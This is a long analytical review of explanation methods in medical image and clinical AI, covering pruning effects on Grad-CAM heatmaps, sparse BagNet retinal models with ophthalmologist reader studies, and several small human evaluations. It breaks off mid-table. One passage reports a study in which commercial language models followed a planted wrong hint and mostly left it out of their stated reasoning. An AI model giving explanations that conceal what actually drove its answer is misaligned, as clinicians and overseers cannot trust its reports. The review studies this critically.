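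Heatmap quality showed no consistent link with disease frequency, but the test was weak. Khalid and colleagues calculated both heatmap measures on 500 images from each collection, chosen to keep the natural mix of diseases. Only 55 of the 21,081 X-rays in the full test set show a calcified aorta, so a sample of 500 would contain about one. The skin-lesion sample would contain about eight images of dermatofibroma, the rarest lesion. Clinicians therefore can't take the result as evidence that heatmaps are reliable for the rarest diseases.

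### Whether the pruning method or the retraining made the difference

Khalid and colleagues conclude that gradient-based pruning methods preserve explanations better at high sparsity. But the two methods that did well, SNIP and GraSP, were also the only two that included retraining. They pruned a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and the sparse network was then trained on the medical images. Magnitude and random pruning removed weights from a finished medical model, which was not retrained. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pruning method from that of retraining, but they credit the pruning method in their conclusion.

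The comparisons within each pair are fair. SNIP did better than GraSP when both had retraining, and magnitude pruning did better than random pruning when neither had it, so the choice of which weights to prune matters. The study cannot show whether SNIP would beat magnitude pruning if both had the same training.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), an older study of everyday photographs, suggests that sparse pathways might not let clinicians audit a model's reasoning. The researchers retrained the networks after every kind of pruning. Magnitude pruning of a finished network gave higher accuracy than applying SNIP or GraSP before training. When the researchers randomly shuffled which weights SNIP and GraSP kept within each layer, accuracy stayed the same or improved, so the useful information was how many weights to keep in each layer rather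 than which ones.

That result may not carry over completely, because Frankle and colleagues applied the methods to networks with random weights, while Khalid and colleagues started from pretrained ones. When Frankle's team applied SNIP later in training, shuffling did reduce accuracy. Two more sets of runs on the medical images would help settle this, one retraining the magnitude-pruned networks and one shuffling SNIP's connections before training.

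Retraining also makes the overlap scores harder to interpret. At 5 per cent sparsity, a magnitude-pruned network is almost identical to the dense one, so their heatmaps should be nearly identical too. A SNIP network has had its own training run, and two dense networks trained separately might also produce different heatmaps. Khalid and colleagues do not report how much the heatmaps of two such dense networks overlap. If that overlap were only 0.5, a SNIP network with an overlap of 0.5 would show no effect of pruning.

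Light magnitude pruning leaves a hospital with nearly the same model it has already validated. SNIP may perform better at high sparsity, but the hospital would have to validate the result as a new model.

### When a changed heatmap is correct

The pruned model's heatmap can be faithful even if it overlaps little with the dense model's. Suppose the dense model recognises pneumonia from text printed by a portable scanner, and after pruning and retraining the model uses a shadow in the lung. The two heatmaps would hardly overlap, but both could be faithful, and the change would be an improvement. If they overlapped perfectly, the pruned model would still be relying on the printed text.

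Khalid and colleagues make the general point themselves, and GraSP may be an example of it. Its heatmaps diverged from the dense model's immediately, while its AOPC stayed fairly steady. But Khalid and colleagues report no control with regions masked in random order, so fragility could inflate the AOPC of pruned models, as it inflated the deletion scores of pruned vision transformers.

The collapse of heatmaps under magnitude pruning can also be interpreted in more than one way. For ResNet-50 on X-rays, only 3.4 per cent of the activations in the layer Grad-CAM uses were near zero at 95 per cent sparsity, compared with 58.4 per cent in the dense model. The nodes were still active, but small changes to them had almost no effect on the disease score. Khalid and colleagues say this is the likely reason the explanations failed. But if the score barely responds to the image, a blank heatmap is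 the right explanation, and the problem is with the model.

The team rescaled each heat map to run from 0 to 1, which makes very faint traces look as strong as a normal result. A clinician might therefore not see a blank map even when the model was hardly using the image. Displaying the size of the original values as well could make this clear.

The share of near-zero slopes is not a reliable warning on its own. In DenseNet-121 on X-rays, it rose from 65.5 per cent before pruning to 93.3 per cent with GraSP, but AOPC stayed fairly steady.

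### Why a heatmap cannot confirm a pathway

Grad-CAM uses only one late layer, so two networks could reach the same activations and gradients there through different pathways and produce identical heatmaps. A stable heatmap is therefore no evidence that pruning preserved the pathway. Neither heatmap measure involves ablating any part of the network.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a modified VGG-16 whose predictions could not depend on the bottom 24 per cent of the image. They permanently set to zero the weights that carried information from the lower part of the last convolutional layer. The network still learned to classify photographs well, but Grad-CAM highlighted objects in the part of the image that the network could not use.

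The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. If a channel matters in the upper half, the method also adds heat wherever that channel is active in the lower half. The networks in the medical study are less prone to this error because they average each channel over all positions before making a prediction. The experiment still shows that a heatmap can contradict a pathway that is known for certain. Finding such a contradiction in a clinical model would require ablation.

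### Claims that pruning keeps a model transparent

Several papers are more optimistic about pruning and explanation, but they measured different things. Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, used explanation methods to decide what to prune. They scored each neuron's relevance to the predictions on ten training images per class, then removed the neurons with the lowest scores. They tried this on three kinds of network and four medical collections, including bone X-rays, endoscopy images and fetal ultrasound scans. (The paper describes the fourth as images for diagnosing a leg-nerve injury, but its reference is to chest X-rays of Covid-19, pneumonia and healthy patients.)

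Malik and colleagues write that the method preserves both performance and transparency, but they report results only for accuracy. They did not compare heatmaps before and after pruning, ablate a pathway or show anything to a clinician. Relevance scores give a reason for removing each pruned neuron, but they do not make the remaining neurons easier to understand.

The accuracy results are also weaker than the summary suggests. The paper describes pruning of 40 to 50 per cent as "lossless", but average accuracy across all networks and collections fell by 20 to 26 percentage points with 50 per cent of neurons removed. It hardly changed with 15 per cent removed. Results varied widely by network. Vision transformers often tolerated 65 to 80 per cent pruning, while ResNet-50 was usually stable only up to 30 per cent. Choosing ten images from every class might protect accuracy on rare diseases,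 because each would count as much as a common one, but the paper does not report accuracy for individual diseases.

Suwal and colleagues, whose deletion test on everyday photographs appeared to favour moderate pruning, also examined the concepts a network uses. They extracted groups of similar image patches that influenced its recognition of parachutes. In the unpruned network, the main groups showed coloured canopies against the sky. From 30 per cent sparsity, the groups increasingly mixed canopies with unrelated textures and water, and by 70 per cent most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had barely changed. Yet for one of the two heatmap methods, the deletion test gave its best results at 50 to 70 per cent sparsity, so the same network can appear more interpretable by one measure and less by another. The concept analysis is suggestive at most, because it covered one class and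 relied on visual inspection.

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to name an object from the 10 per cent of a photograph that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The workers were right 85.8 per cent of the time with the unpruned network, 86.4 per cent when half the weights remained, and 82.1 per cent when a quarter remained. The gain from mild pruning is very small, and the test measures plausibility. For one photograph of a chainsaw, only one worker in five recognised the object from the unpruned network's map. Merkle and colleagues think this network relied more on the person's pose and a nearby tree. If so, the map that workers found hard to read showed a shortcut that an auditor would want to find.

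Tests of the heatmaps themselves also give differing results. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, found that removing only the least important neurons badly corrupted explanations while predictions stayed steady. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, pruned networks that interpret street scenes and rooms. Faithfulness, measured by masking, mostly held until about 90 per cent sparsity when they removed individual weights, but could fall sooner when they removed whole groups of weights. The two results are compatible if pruning changes a heatmap without making it less faithful to the pruned model.

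Demetriou and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is negligible because the networks with unfaithful heatmaps also perform too badly to use. This may be reasonable for street scenes, where a failing network is easy to notice. But an X-ray classifier can keep an acceptable average performance while losing the ability to detect a disease that affects one patient in 400. A hospital would notice only if it checked performance on each disease separately and included the patients to whom the pruned model gives a near-zero probability of having that disease.

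## Sparse BagNet: ophthalmologists reading retinal images with the model's evidence

A sparse BagNet calculates its prediction from a heatmap, whereas Grad-CAM draws its heatmap after a network has made its prediction, so the two may not match. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, designed the sparse BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes. The group later tested the network with six ophthalmologists. Unlike the radiologists in the study by Holste and colleagues, these readers saw both the model's predictions and its evidence.

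### From patches to a prediction

The network takes a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels and scores it in small overlapping patches, each 33 pixels square and 8 pixels from the next. That makes about 3,600 patches. A positive score, e, counts as evidence of disease and a negative one as evidence of a healthy eye. The overall score is the average:

score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

An older design, BagNet, also worked patch by patch, but it averaged the patches' features before weighting them, so no patch had its own score. Djoumessi and colleagues weighted each patch's features first and then averaged the results. Both steps are sums, so changing their order leaves the prediction unchanged, just as doubling two numbers and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them and then doubling.

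Thousands of small scores would still be impossible to follow. Training therefore minimises

prediction error + λ × (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|)

which pushes most of the scores towards zero. A larger λ gives an emptier map. This is the Lasso's penalty, but on patch scores instead of weights. A sparse BagNet is therefore not a sparse network in the usual sense, because nothing removes connections from the layers that score each patch. Only the map is sparse.

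The penalty made the map much more specific. On 15 photographs in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions, it raised the average share of positively scored patches that contained a lesion from 22 to 79 per cent. When she looked again at the apparent false alarms, she decided that almost all probably contained lesions she had missed, although knowing that the model had picked them out may have influenced her.

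### A retina with five patches

Suppose a photograph has only five patches. (The network makes one map for each class, and the scores here are the differences between the two.)

| Patch | What it shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small haemorrhage | +8 |
| 2 | A red dot, perhaps a microaneurysm (a bulge in a tiny vessel) | +4 |
| 3 | A normal vessel | −2 |
| 4 | Background | 0 |
| 5 | Background | 0 |

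The scores add up to 10, so the average is 2, which the network converts to an 88 per cent probability of disease. Setting patch 1 to zero lowers the average to 0.4 and the probability to 60 per cent. Setting patch 2 to zero as well lowers them to −0.4 and 40 per cent, which changes the prediction to "healthy".

Deleting a patch changes the average by that patch's score divided by the number of patches, whatever else is missing. Unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the other patches cannot compensate for the deletion. Zero also has a clear meaning here, since a patch that scores zero favours neither answer. The last step uses only the map, so no experiment is needed to show that the map is sufficient for that step.

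This certainty applies to deleting a score, not to painting over part of the photograph. Away from the edges, every pixel belongs to at least 16 overlapping patches, so covering a haemorrhage would change the scores of all the patches that overlap it. Finding out by how much would require running the network again.

The guarantee also covers the whole map, including the negative scores. In the 2023 tests on diseased eyes, on average only 37 per cent of the nonzero scores favoured disease. A display that marks only the positive patches therefore leaves out many terms of the sum, such as the −2 in the example.

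### How the network scores a patch

A clinician can audit only the final step, which adds up the patch scores. The map does not show why patch 2 scored +4. The network may have responded to a microaneurysm or to a speck of dust on the camera lens. Ordinary neural network layers produce the score, and auditing them would take the circuit searches and ablations that researchers use on other networks.

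The small patches narrow down which features the network could have used. If a high-scoring patch contains only dust, an ophthalmologist can quickly reject it, because the score cannot depend on anything outside the patch. But if the patch contains both dust and a microaneurysm, the ophthalmologist will probably approve it, even if the score came from the dust.

That advantage disappears when the patches are large. *Soft-CAM* (2025) adds the same kind of evidence map to ordinary image networks such as ResNet-50. A single point on ResNet-50's final map can respond to an area of 427 by 427 pixels, about 70 per cent of a retinal photograph, according to *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens, 2025). The scores still add up to the decision, but a high score in one place no longer means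 the evidence is there.

Small patches and a strong penalty made the 2023 network worse at recognising severe disease. On a five-point retinopathy scale, its overall accuracy was 85.0 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for the same design without the penalty. But it recognised none of the severe cases and graded 95 per cent of them as moderate, whereas the network without the penalty recognised 52 per cent. As with the pruned X-ray classifiers, the loss had little effect on average accuracy, because only 3 per cent of the photographs showed severe disease.

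Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the design cannot handle the larger lesions of advanced disease. Patch size cannot be the whole reason, since the version without the penalty used the same patches. The penalty may count against large lesions because every patch they cover adds to it. The hybrid model reduced the problem by sharing information between patches before scoring them. A patch's score can then depend on its neighbours, which makes this version harder to check than the original.

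### Training and testing for early disease

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse BagNet for a study with ophthalmologists. The model's task was to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with any retinopathy, including mild cases, which usually cause no symptoms and are hard for even experienced ophthalmologists to detect. The training set contained 34,350 photographs from a screening programme that began in California.

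On 6,956 test photographs, the sparse BagNet was 90.6 per cent accurate, compared with 91.4 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. The paper calls the two comparable, but the sparse BagNet detected 71 per cent of the diseased eyes and the ResNet 77 per cent. Their AUCs were 0.904 and 0.935, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. In a screening programme, missing six more of every 100 diseased eyes would be a real drawback to weigh against the benefit of a readable map.

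Without retraining the network, the team also tested it on ten outside collections from seven countries, none of them in Africa. Accuracy ranged from 77 per cent on a Paraguayan collection, which had many poor-quality images, to 97 per cent on an Indian one. The sparse BagNet had a higher AUC than the ResNet on four collections and a lower one on six.

To present the evidence to clinicians, the team put up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 test photographs, and 96 per cent of the boxes contained a marked lesion. The figure was 97 per cent for moderate disease but only 78 per cent for mild disease. The paper calls this difference minor, but more than one box in five contained no marked lesion at the stage where readers need the most help. Of the boxes from guided backpropagation, a heatmap method for the ResNet, 66 per cent contained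 lesions.

### Six ophthalmologists and three tasks

The six readers had between 4 and 17 years of clinical experience, with a median of 9. Three had co-written the paper and had also marked the lesions on the 65 photographs. In each of three tasks, every reader looked at 60 photographs and decided whether each eye had retinopathy. They had no help in the first task, saw the model's prediction and its confidence in the second, and saw the boxes as well in the third.

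Each set contained photographs of 20 healthy eyes, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. The team chose the photographs so that the model classified 15 in each group correctly and 5 incorrectly. Its accuracy on each set was therefore 75 per cent, well below its normal level, so readers had more mistakes to find than they would in practice.

| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
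|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Reader's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The moderate figures follow from the other three accuracy rows. Readers became more accurate, but their confidence did not change significantly.

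Unaided readers did very badly. Labelling every photograph as diseased would have scored 66.7 per cent. The photographs were deliberately difficult, and the readers had no other information about the patients.

### Separating the boxes from the prediction

Accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points between the first task and the third, but the prediction alone accounted for 14.7 of them. The boxes added 2.8 points, or 10 more correct answers out of 360, which could easily be chance. In the doctoral thesis *Self-Explainable Machine Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Djoumessi nevertheless credits the explanations with improving accuracy by 17 per cent. The reader study reports 17.5 points as the rise for mild disease, but that number matches the figures for all photographs, and the rise for mild disease was 25 points.

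The evidence for the boxes is strongest in mild disease. Readers did significantly better with boxes than with no help (p = 0.0003), but not with the prediction alone (p = 0.096). Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations are most effective for difficult decisions. But testing whether the boxes add anything to the prediction requires comparing the second task with the third, and that gain of 11.7 points was not significant (p = 0.13). The gain may be real, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

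The published intervals also understate the uncertainty. The statistical model included the task and the grade of disease but not the reader, so it treated 360 answers from six people as if they came from 360 people. If one or two readers benefited greatly from the boxes and the others did not, the analysis would not show it.

The effect on speed was much clearer. Boxes cut the time per photograph by 4.2 seconds, or 26 per cent, compared with the prediction alone (p < 0.0001). But the paper's description of the method does not mention randomising the order of the tasks. If everyone did the task with boxes last, practice could account for some of the reduction, but probably not all of it, because readers were no faster in the second task than in the first.

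The design therefore measures only what boxes add for a reader who already knows the prediction. No reader saw boxes without a prediction, boxes in random places, or boxes around lesions that the model had ignored. Without these controls, the time saved does not show that readers used the boxes to check the model's reasons, because the boxes may only have shown them where to look. A lesion detector with no connection to the prediction might have saved as much time.

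A further condition could test whether faithfulness matters. Half the readers would see the sparse BagNet's own boxes, and the other half would see equally many boxes around real lesions that had little effect on its score. If both groups caught the same number of the model's errors, the link between the boxes and the model's calculation would not have helped readers catch errors.

### When the model was wrong

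The model was wrong about 15 photographs in each task, which gives 90 answers from the six readers. On these photographs, neither the prediction nor the boxes significantly affected the readers' accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did not harm the readers' decisions, in contrast to earlier studies of doctors working with AI.

With so few answers, the study could easily have missed a fall of ten percentage points. More importantly for an audit, there was no sign that boxes helped readers notice the errors. Accuracy on these photographs was about the same with boxes as with the prediction alone (p = 0.95). Readers also decided faster with boxes (p = 0.003), even though these cases needed closer checking. They had been warned before the third task that some boxes might contain healthy tissue.

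Two-thirds of the errors were diseased eyes that the model had called healthy, and boxes around evidence *for* disease are poorly suited to exposing these errors. Such a photograph may have few boxes or none, so the reader has to search the retina unaided. A reader who finds a haemorrhage with no box around it could infer that the model gave it little weight, but with a limit of 12 boxes, a missing box can also mean that other patches scored higher.

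The model may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. The team showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the model had confidently classified as diseased but that were labelled healthy in the dataset. The boxes typically contained real signs of retinopathy, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis. In two of the published examples, the clinicians disagreed on the diagnosis because the boxes contained only a single microaneurysm.

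The model trained on labels from the same dataset that the study used to mark the readers' answers, so it had learned roughly where that dataset's graders set the boundary between healthy and mildly diseased eyes. Part of the readers' improvement, especially the jump from 57 to 84 per cent on healthy eyes, may have come from adopting that boundary rather than seeing more in the photographs. A panel of specialists could grade the photographs afresh to determine how much of the improvement came from this.

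The same review contains the study's best examples of auditing. In one photograph, the clinicians interpreted the boxed spots as opacities or inflammatory cells in the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. In another, one clinician saw crystals in the vitreous and the other suspected a recent steroid injection. In both cases, a doctor could see that the model had counted something other than retinopathy as evidence of retinopathy, and could overrule the prediction. The paper reports that such cases occur "sometimes", so they show that the boxes can reveal a bad reason, but not how often a busy reader would notice it. Experiments with deliberately biased models test more directly whether readers notice.

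### Epiretinal membrane and later models

The group has also applied the design to optical coherence tomography scans, which, unlike photographs, show the retina in cross-section. *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane*, a preprint from June 2025, describes a sparse BagNet that uses these scans to detect an epiretinal membrane, a thin sheet of fibrous tissue on the surface of the retina that can distort or blur vision. The network performed about as well as a comparable black-box model, worked on outside data and predicted related changes in the retina.

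In a user study, ophthalmologists judged the network's visual explanations, and the preprint reports that these aligned well with clinical expertise. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, and the architecture guarantees that the highlighted regions contributed to the score. Together these are stronger than either alone, but they do not establish that an ophthalmologist could use the map to catch a mistake. Explanations of wrong predictions matter most for that, and they should look less convincing to an expert than explanations of correct ones.

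The latest version was trained on much more data. In *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images*, Ofosu Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026) trained a BagNet on 802,360 retinal photographs without labels, so that developers could then adapt it to particular diseases. The adapted model did better than RETFound, a widely used retinal model with 16 times as many parameters, on three of seven outside collections and worse on the other four.

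With a sparsity penalty, 67 per cent of the model's ten highest-scoring patches contained a lesion on an Indian collection of retinal photographs, compared with 38 per cent for RETFound's heatmaps. The 2025 sparse BagNet had reached 80 per cent on the same collection, although the two papers selected patches in slightly different ways. Training on many more photographs has therefore not clearly made the evidence more precise.

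The new model also places each photograph as a dot on a two-dimensional chart, where eyes with similar disease tend to lie close together. The chart shows the whole dataset at once, which the patch scores cannot do, and it may help developers find borderline cases. But it comes from a separate branch of the network, and the prediction does not depend on it. Ofosu Mensah and colleagues did not readjust that branch after adapting the rest of the network to each disease. A dot among the healthy eyes therefore does not prove that the classifier treated the photograph as healthy, whereas the patch scores always add up to its decision. The researchers tested neither the chart nor the evidence maps with clinicians.

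## Medical experts rating, predicting and finding errors in displayed pathways

The study of the sparse BagNet measured how well ophthalmologists diagnosed when shown an explanation. In other, less demanding human tests, researchers show people an explanation and record whether they like it, whether it helps them predict something about the model, or whether they notice an error the researchers inserted.

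One way to compare these checks is to ask how well each would rate a plausible but false explanation, such as "a shadow in the lung" for an X-ray classifier that relied on text printed by the scanner. If a false explanation would score well, a good score is no reason to trust a pathway. Four small studies differ widely in how well such an explanation would score, and only three of them used medical experts.

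### Clinicians' opinions of PatWay-Net

PatWay-Net predicts whether a patient with symptoms of sepsis will go to intensive care. Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways*, trained it on records from a Dutch hospital. (The "patient pathway" of the title is the patient's course through the hospital, not a route through a network.)

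The network keeps its inputs apart. Age and other fixed facts each pass through a small network of their own. Measurements that change during the stay, such as the white blood cell count, pass through a recurrent network, which updates its state with each new value. Masks like those in P-NET remove every weight that would let one measurement affect another. The last layer adds up the results:

score = effect of age + effect of white cell count + … + effect of low blood pressure

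and converts the total into a probability. The most accurate version also has a term for an interaction between measurements. Its AUC was 0.734, compared with 0.684 for logistic regression and 0.757 for a recurrent network without the masks. The AUC varied by about 0.05 between test splits, so the price of keeping the inputs apart is uncertain but probably small.

Because the score is a sum, Zilker and colleagues can plot each term exactly. They put the plots on a dashboard and interviewed clinicians from different hospitals and specialties. All the clinicians found the plots useful for seeing at a glance what had caused a prediction. They preferred simple plots because they usually have to act quickly, and said the dashboard would increase their trust in the predictions.

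The interview answers are helpful to someone designing a dashboard, but they don't depend on whether the plots match the model. Curves copied from a medical textbook might have earned the same praise, or more. In PatWay-Net, the predicted chance of intensive care falls as patients get older, which Zilker and colleagues call counter-intuitive. They suggest that the patients were already old (the median age was 75) or that the hospital had special rules for patients above a certain age. If the second explanation is right, a low score for a 90-year-old may mean that doctors there seldom send such patients to intensive care, not that the patient is in little danger. Clinicians need to know this, but in an interview they would probably prefer a false curve that rose with age.

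The white cell count has the opposite problem, because almost any curve would look reasonable. For the patient on the dashboard, a lower count raises the score. Zilker and colleagues explain that a falling count can mean an overwhelmed immune system, but also that a high count is a typical sign of infection. The count's effect on this patient's score was already high before anyone had measured it. If the software stores a missing count as zero, the left end of the curve may represent untested patients rather than patients with very few white cells, and a doctor could approve the plot without suspecting this.

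Zilker and colleagues removed the patient's diagnosis from the inputs because nearly all patients with certain diagnoses went on to intensive care, apparently under a hospital rule. They could have run a harder test by showing clinicians a second dashboard, from a model that still had the diagnosis, and counting how many objected to this known fault.

### Teachers' preferences for InterpretCC

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, in *InterpretCC*, describe a model that sends each case through a few named groups of inputs. A gate, which is itself a neural network, gives each group a weight g, and each group has its own network f:

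prediction = g₁ × f₁(group 1) + g₂ × f₂(group 2) + …

Many of the groups have a weight of zero and drop out of the sum. In a simpler version, called feature gating, the gate chooses individual inputs instead of groups. Swamy and colleagues write that the model supports explanations of the form "because and only because" the case belonged to certain categories.

That goes too far, because the gate uses every input to choose a group. Suppose a hospital's model has groups for laboratory results, vital signs and administrative data. The gate has learned to choose the laboratory group whenever the request comes from intensive care, and the laboratory network gives nearly everyone a high risk. The display would attribute the prediction to laboratory results and show a weight of zero for administrative data, although the ward, which is administrative data, determined the result. Changing the ward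 and rerunning the whole model would expose this, but ablating the administrative network would not, since it is already off.

Fifty-six teachers, not clinicians, judged the explanations. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Each saw predictions of whether four students would pass an online course in signal processing, with explanations from four models, and scored the explanations from 1 to 5. NAM is an older design that adds up a separate effect for each input, much as PatWay-Net does, and SENN learns its own concepts.

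| | Feature gating | Group routing | SENN | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Lets me judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Has enough detail | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Overall, weighted by importance | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

Swamy and colleagues did not tell the teachers which students had passed or how accurate the models were, to avoid biasing them. This is sensible in a study of preferences, but it means the second row shows only how far teachers felt able to judge the model, and there is no way to tell whether they judged it correctly. The presentation may also have affected the results, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge, because they had to rework the SENN and NAM explanations heavily for a lay audience.

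The third row suggests that asking readers whether an explanation is complete can be misleading. Group routing and NAM got the lowest scores for detail, even though their explanations cover everything the model uses to predict, according to the paper's comparison of methods.

The study's only medical component is a benchmark of measurements from 569 breast tissue samples. A hospital that followed the teachers' preference for feature gating would have chosen the least accurate of three designs. Feature gating classified 78.2 per cent of the samples correctly, compared with 89.7 per cent for an ordinary network and 94.9 per cent for group routing.

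The benchmark also shows how easily a wrong label can go unnoticed. Swamy and colleagues describe the 30 measurements as ten from each of three cell nuclei, and they made each nucleus a group. According to the dataset's documentation, the 30 values are actually the average, the standard error and the most extreme values of ten measurements across all the nuclei in an image. A pathologist who saw a diagnosis credited to "nucleus 2" would find it plausible, even though the dataset has no such nucleus. The mistaken names did not lower the model's accuracy.

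### Predicting when a feature is active

Experts can also answer questions that have a right answer. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, built a search system that finds medical passages relevant to a question. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as at most 64 active features out of 3,072. The system then ranks the passages by

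match = sum over all features of (activation on the question × activation on the passage)

after scaling each text's activations to the same overall size. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature, based mainly on the texts that activated it most.

Five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the health technology company that employs both researchers, read 30 passages, each with the description of one feature. They rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on the passage. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the feature's actual activity and were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In the other three, the clinicians judged an active feature to be inactive. This is the worse kind of error for an audit, because the feature may be affecting the ranking in a way that its description does not reveal.

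Asking experts to predict which passages a feature responds to, based on its description, is better than asking their opinion of the description, because an appealing but false description can fail the test. If a feature labelled "kidney stones" actually responded to any mention of surgery, the experts would pick the wrong passages.

The test was easier than an audit. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, out of about 2,400. These scores came from an automated version of the test, in which a language model replaced the experts. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the truth across all features, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five collections of text that the autoencoder had not trained on. The experts' 0.81 is not strictly comparable, because it pools answers about different features and averages five people.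 Still, a doctor investigating a bad search result has to interpret whichever features were active, and few of them will be among the best 60.

The choice of passages probably helped too. The feature was strongly active on half of them and inactive on the other half. Bouchacourt and Brison do not describe choosing inactive passages that resembled the active ones, so many were presumably about unrelated subjects. Suppose a feature responds only to kidney stones but is labelled "kidney disease". An expert who saw 15 passages about kidney stones and 15 about skin or teeth would get all 30 right. If the 15 inactive passages were about kidney failure instead, the expert would get only the 15 active ones right, which would show that the label is too broad.

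The paper's worked examples contain natural cases of this sort. In one, the question is how kidney stones affect quality of life. A feature labelled "pandemic impact" was active on both the question and the top-ranked passage, although neither mentions a pandemic. The four displayed features together gave that passage a lead over an irrelevant one, and multiplying the published activations shows that nearly a fifth of this lead came from the "pandemic impact" feature. Perhaps the feature responds to the effect of any health problem on daily life, and the label fits only its strongest examples.

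In another example, the question is which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), and how often. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The table gives each displayed feature's contribution to the match.

| Feature | Acne passage (ranked 4th) | Passage with the answer (ranked 23rd) |
|---|---|---|
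| Laboratory | 0.056 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Surveillance | 0.050 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0 | 0.044 |
| Total for these four | 0.256 | 0.143 |

This is close to what an auditor needs. A paediatrician can see that the system gave too little weight to the patient's age and too much to general words about monitoring. But the "laboratory" feature's label can mislead anyone who relies on it. The feature was inactive on a passage that recommends regular blood tests for fats and liver function, apparently because the passage never uses the word "laboratory".

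However, the experts predicted only whether a feature was active and were not asked to explain a ranking. A feature that is active on a passage adds nothing to the match unless the question also activates it. Researchers can calculate each feature's contribution here by multiplication, but in a language model that writes answers, they would have to ablate an active feature to find out whether it affected the answer. The display is also incomplete. Its four features account for 53 per cent of the acne passage's match and only 35 per cent of the other's, and it does not explain how the first language model turned words into numbers.

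### A flawed explanation of a heart attack

*A Reasoning Pathway Explanation Framework for Clinical AI* (2026) presents a framework that explains heart attack predictions as chains from risk factors through disease mechanisms to the diagnosis, with evidence for the steps. Three physicians scored 11 cases on five aspects of clinical quality. One case contained a deliberately planted error, which all three noticed. That case averaged 2.13 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for the genuine cases.

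The framework maps a prediction onto a graph of 34 cardiology concepts, using intensive-care records and standard medical vocabularies. The nodes in these chains are concepts from that graph, not units whose activations the model computes, so the chains do not appear to come from inside the model. Suppose two models predict a heart attack for the same patient, one because of raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and the other because of the ward that ordered the test. Based on the framework's description, both would get the same explanation.

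So the physicians were judging whether the chains were medically sound, not whether the model had used them. They marked down the flawed chain because it was poor clinical reasoning, which they could see without knowing anything about the prediction. The genuine chains are roughly textbook reasoning, so a textbook chain that had played no part in the prediction should score about as well.

One flawed case is a very limited test, even of medical reasoning. The three physicians spotted that flaw, but this doesn't show how often they would spot a subtler one. Their scores also agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. If that calculation included the flawed case, some of the agreement came from all three giving that case low scores.

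The framework's automatic checks did worse than the physicians. Of six measures of a chain's structure, only its consistency with the prediction could distinguish flawed chains from real ones (AUC 0.81), but a convincing rationalisation is also consistent with the prediction. The physicians complained mainly about thin evidence in complex cases, where a doctor is most likely to want an explanation.

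The reasoning that a language model writes out can be equally detached from its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). For each step in a model's stated reasoning, they blanked out the matching part of the question, one at a time. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a question with several clues may still have the same answer when one is missing.

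Afolabi and colleagues' other main result is harder to dismiss. They added a line to each question saying that one of the wrong options was correct. Without this hint, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but with it they chose the suggested wrong option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half. The researchers could tell when an explanation left out the real influence because they had added the hint themselves, whereas a physician rating the same explanation for logic and completeness would have had only the text to judge.

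### Scoring explanations against the model's behaviour

A stronger design would keep the planted error but take the right answers from the model. In the earlier example of the four-node X-ray classifier, some radiologists would see the true explanation for the image with both printed text and a lung shadow, and others would see the false one.

| Question for the radiologist | Shown "lung shadow" (false) | Shown "printed text" (true) |
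|---|---|---|
| How useful is this explanation? | Probably a high rating | Probably a low rating |
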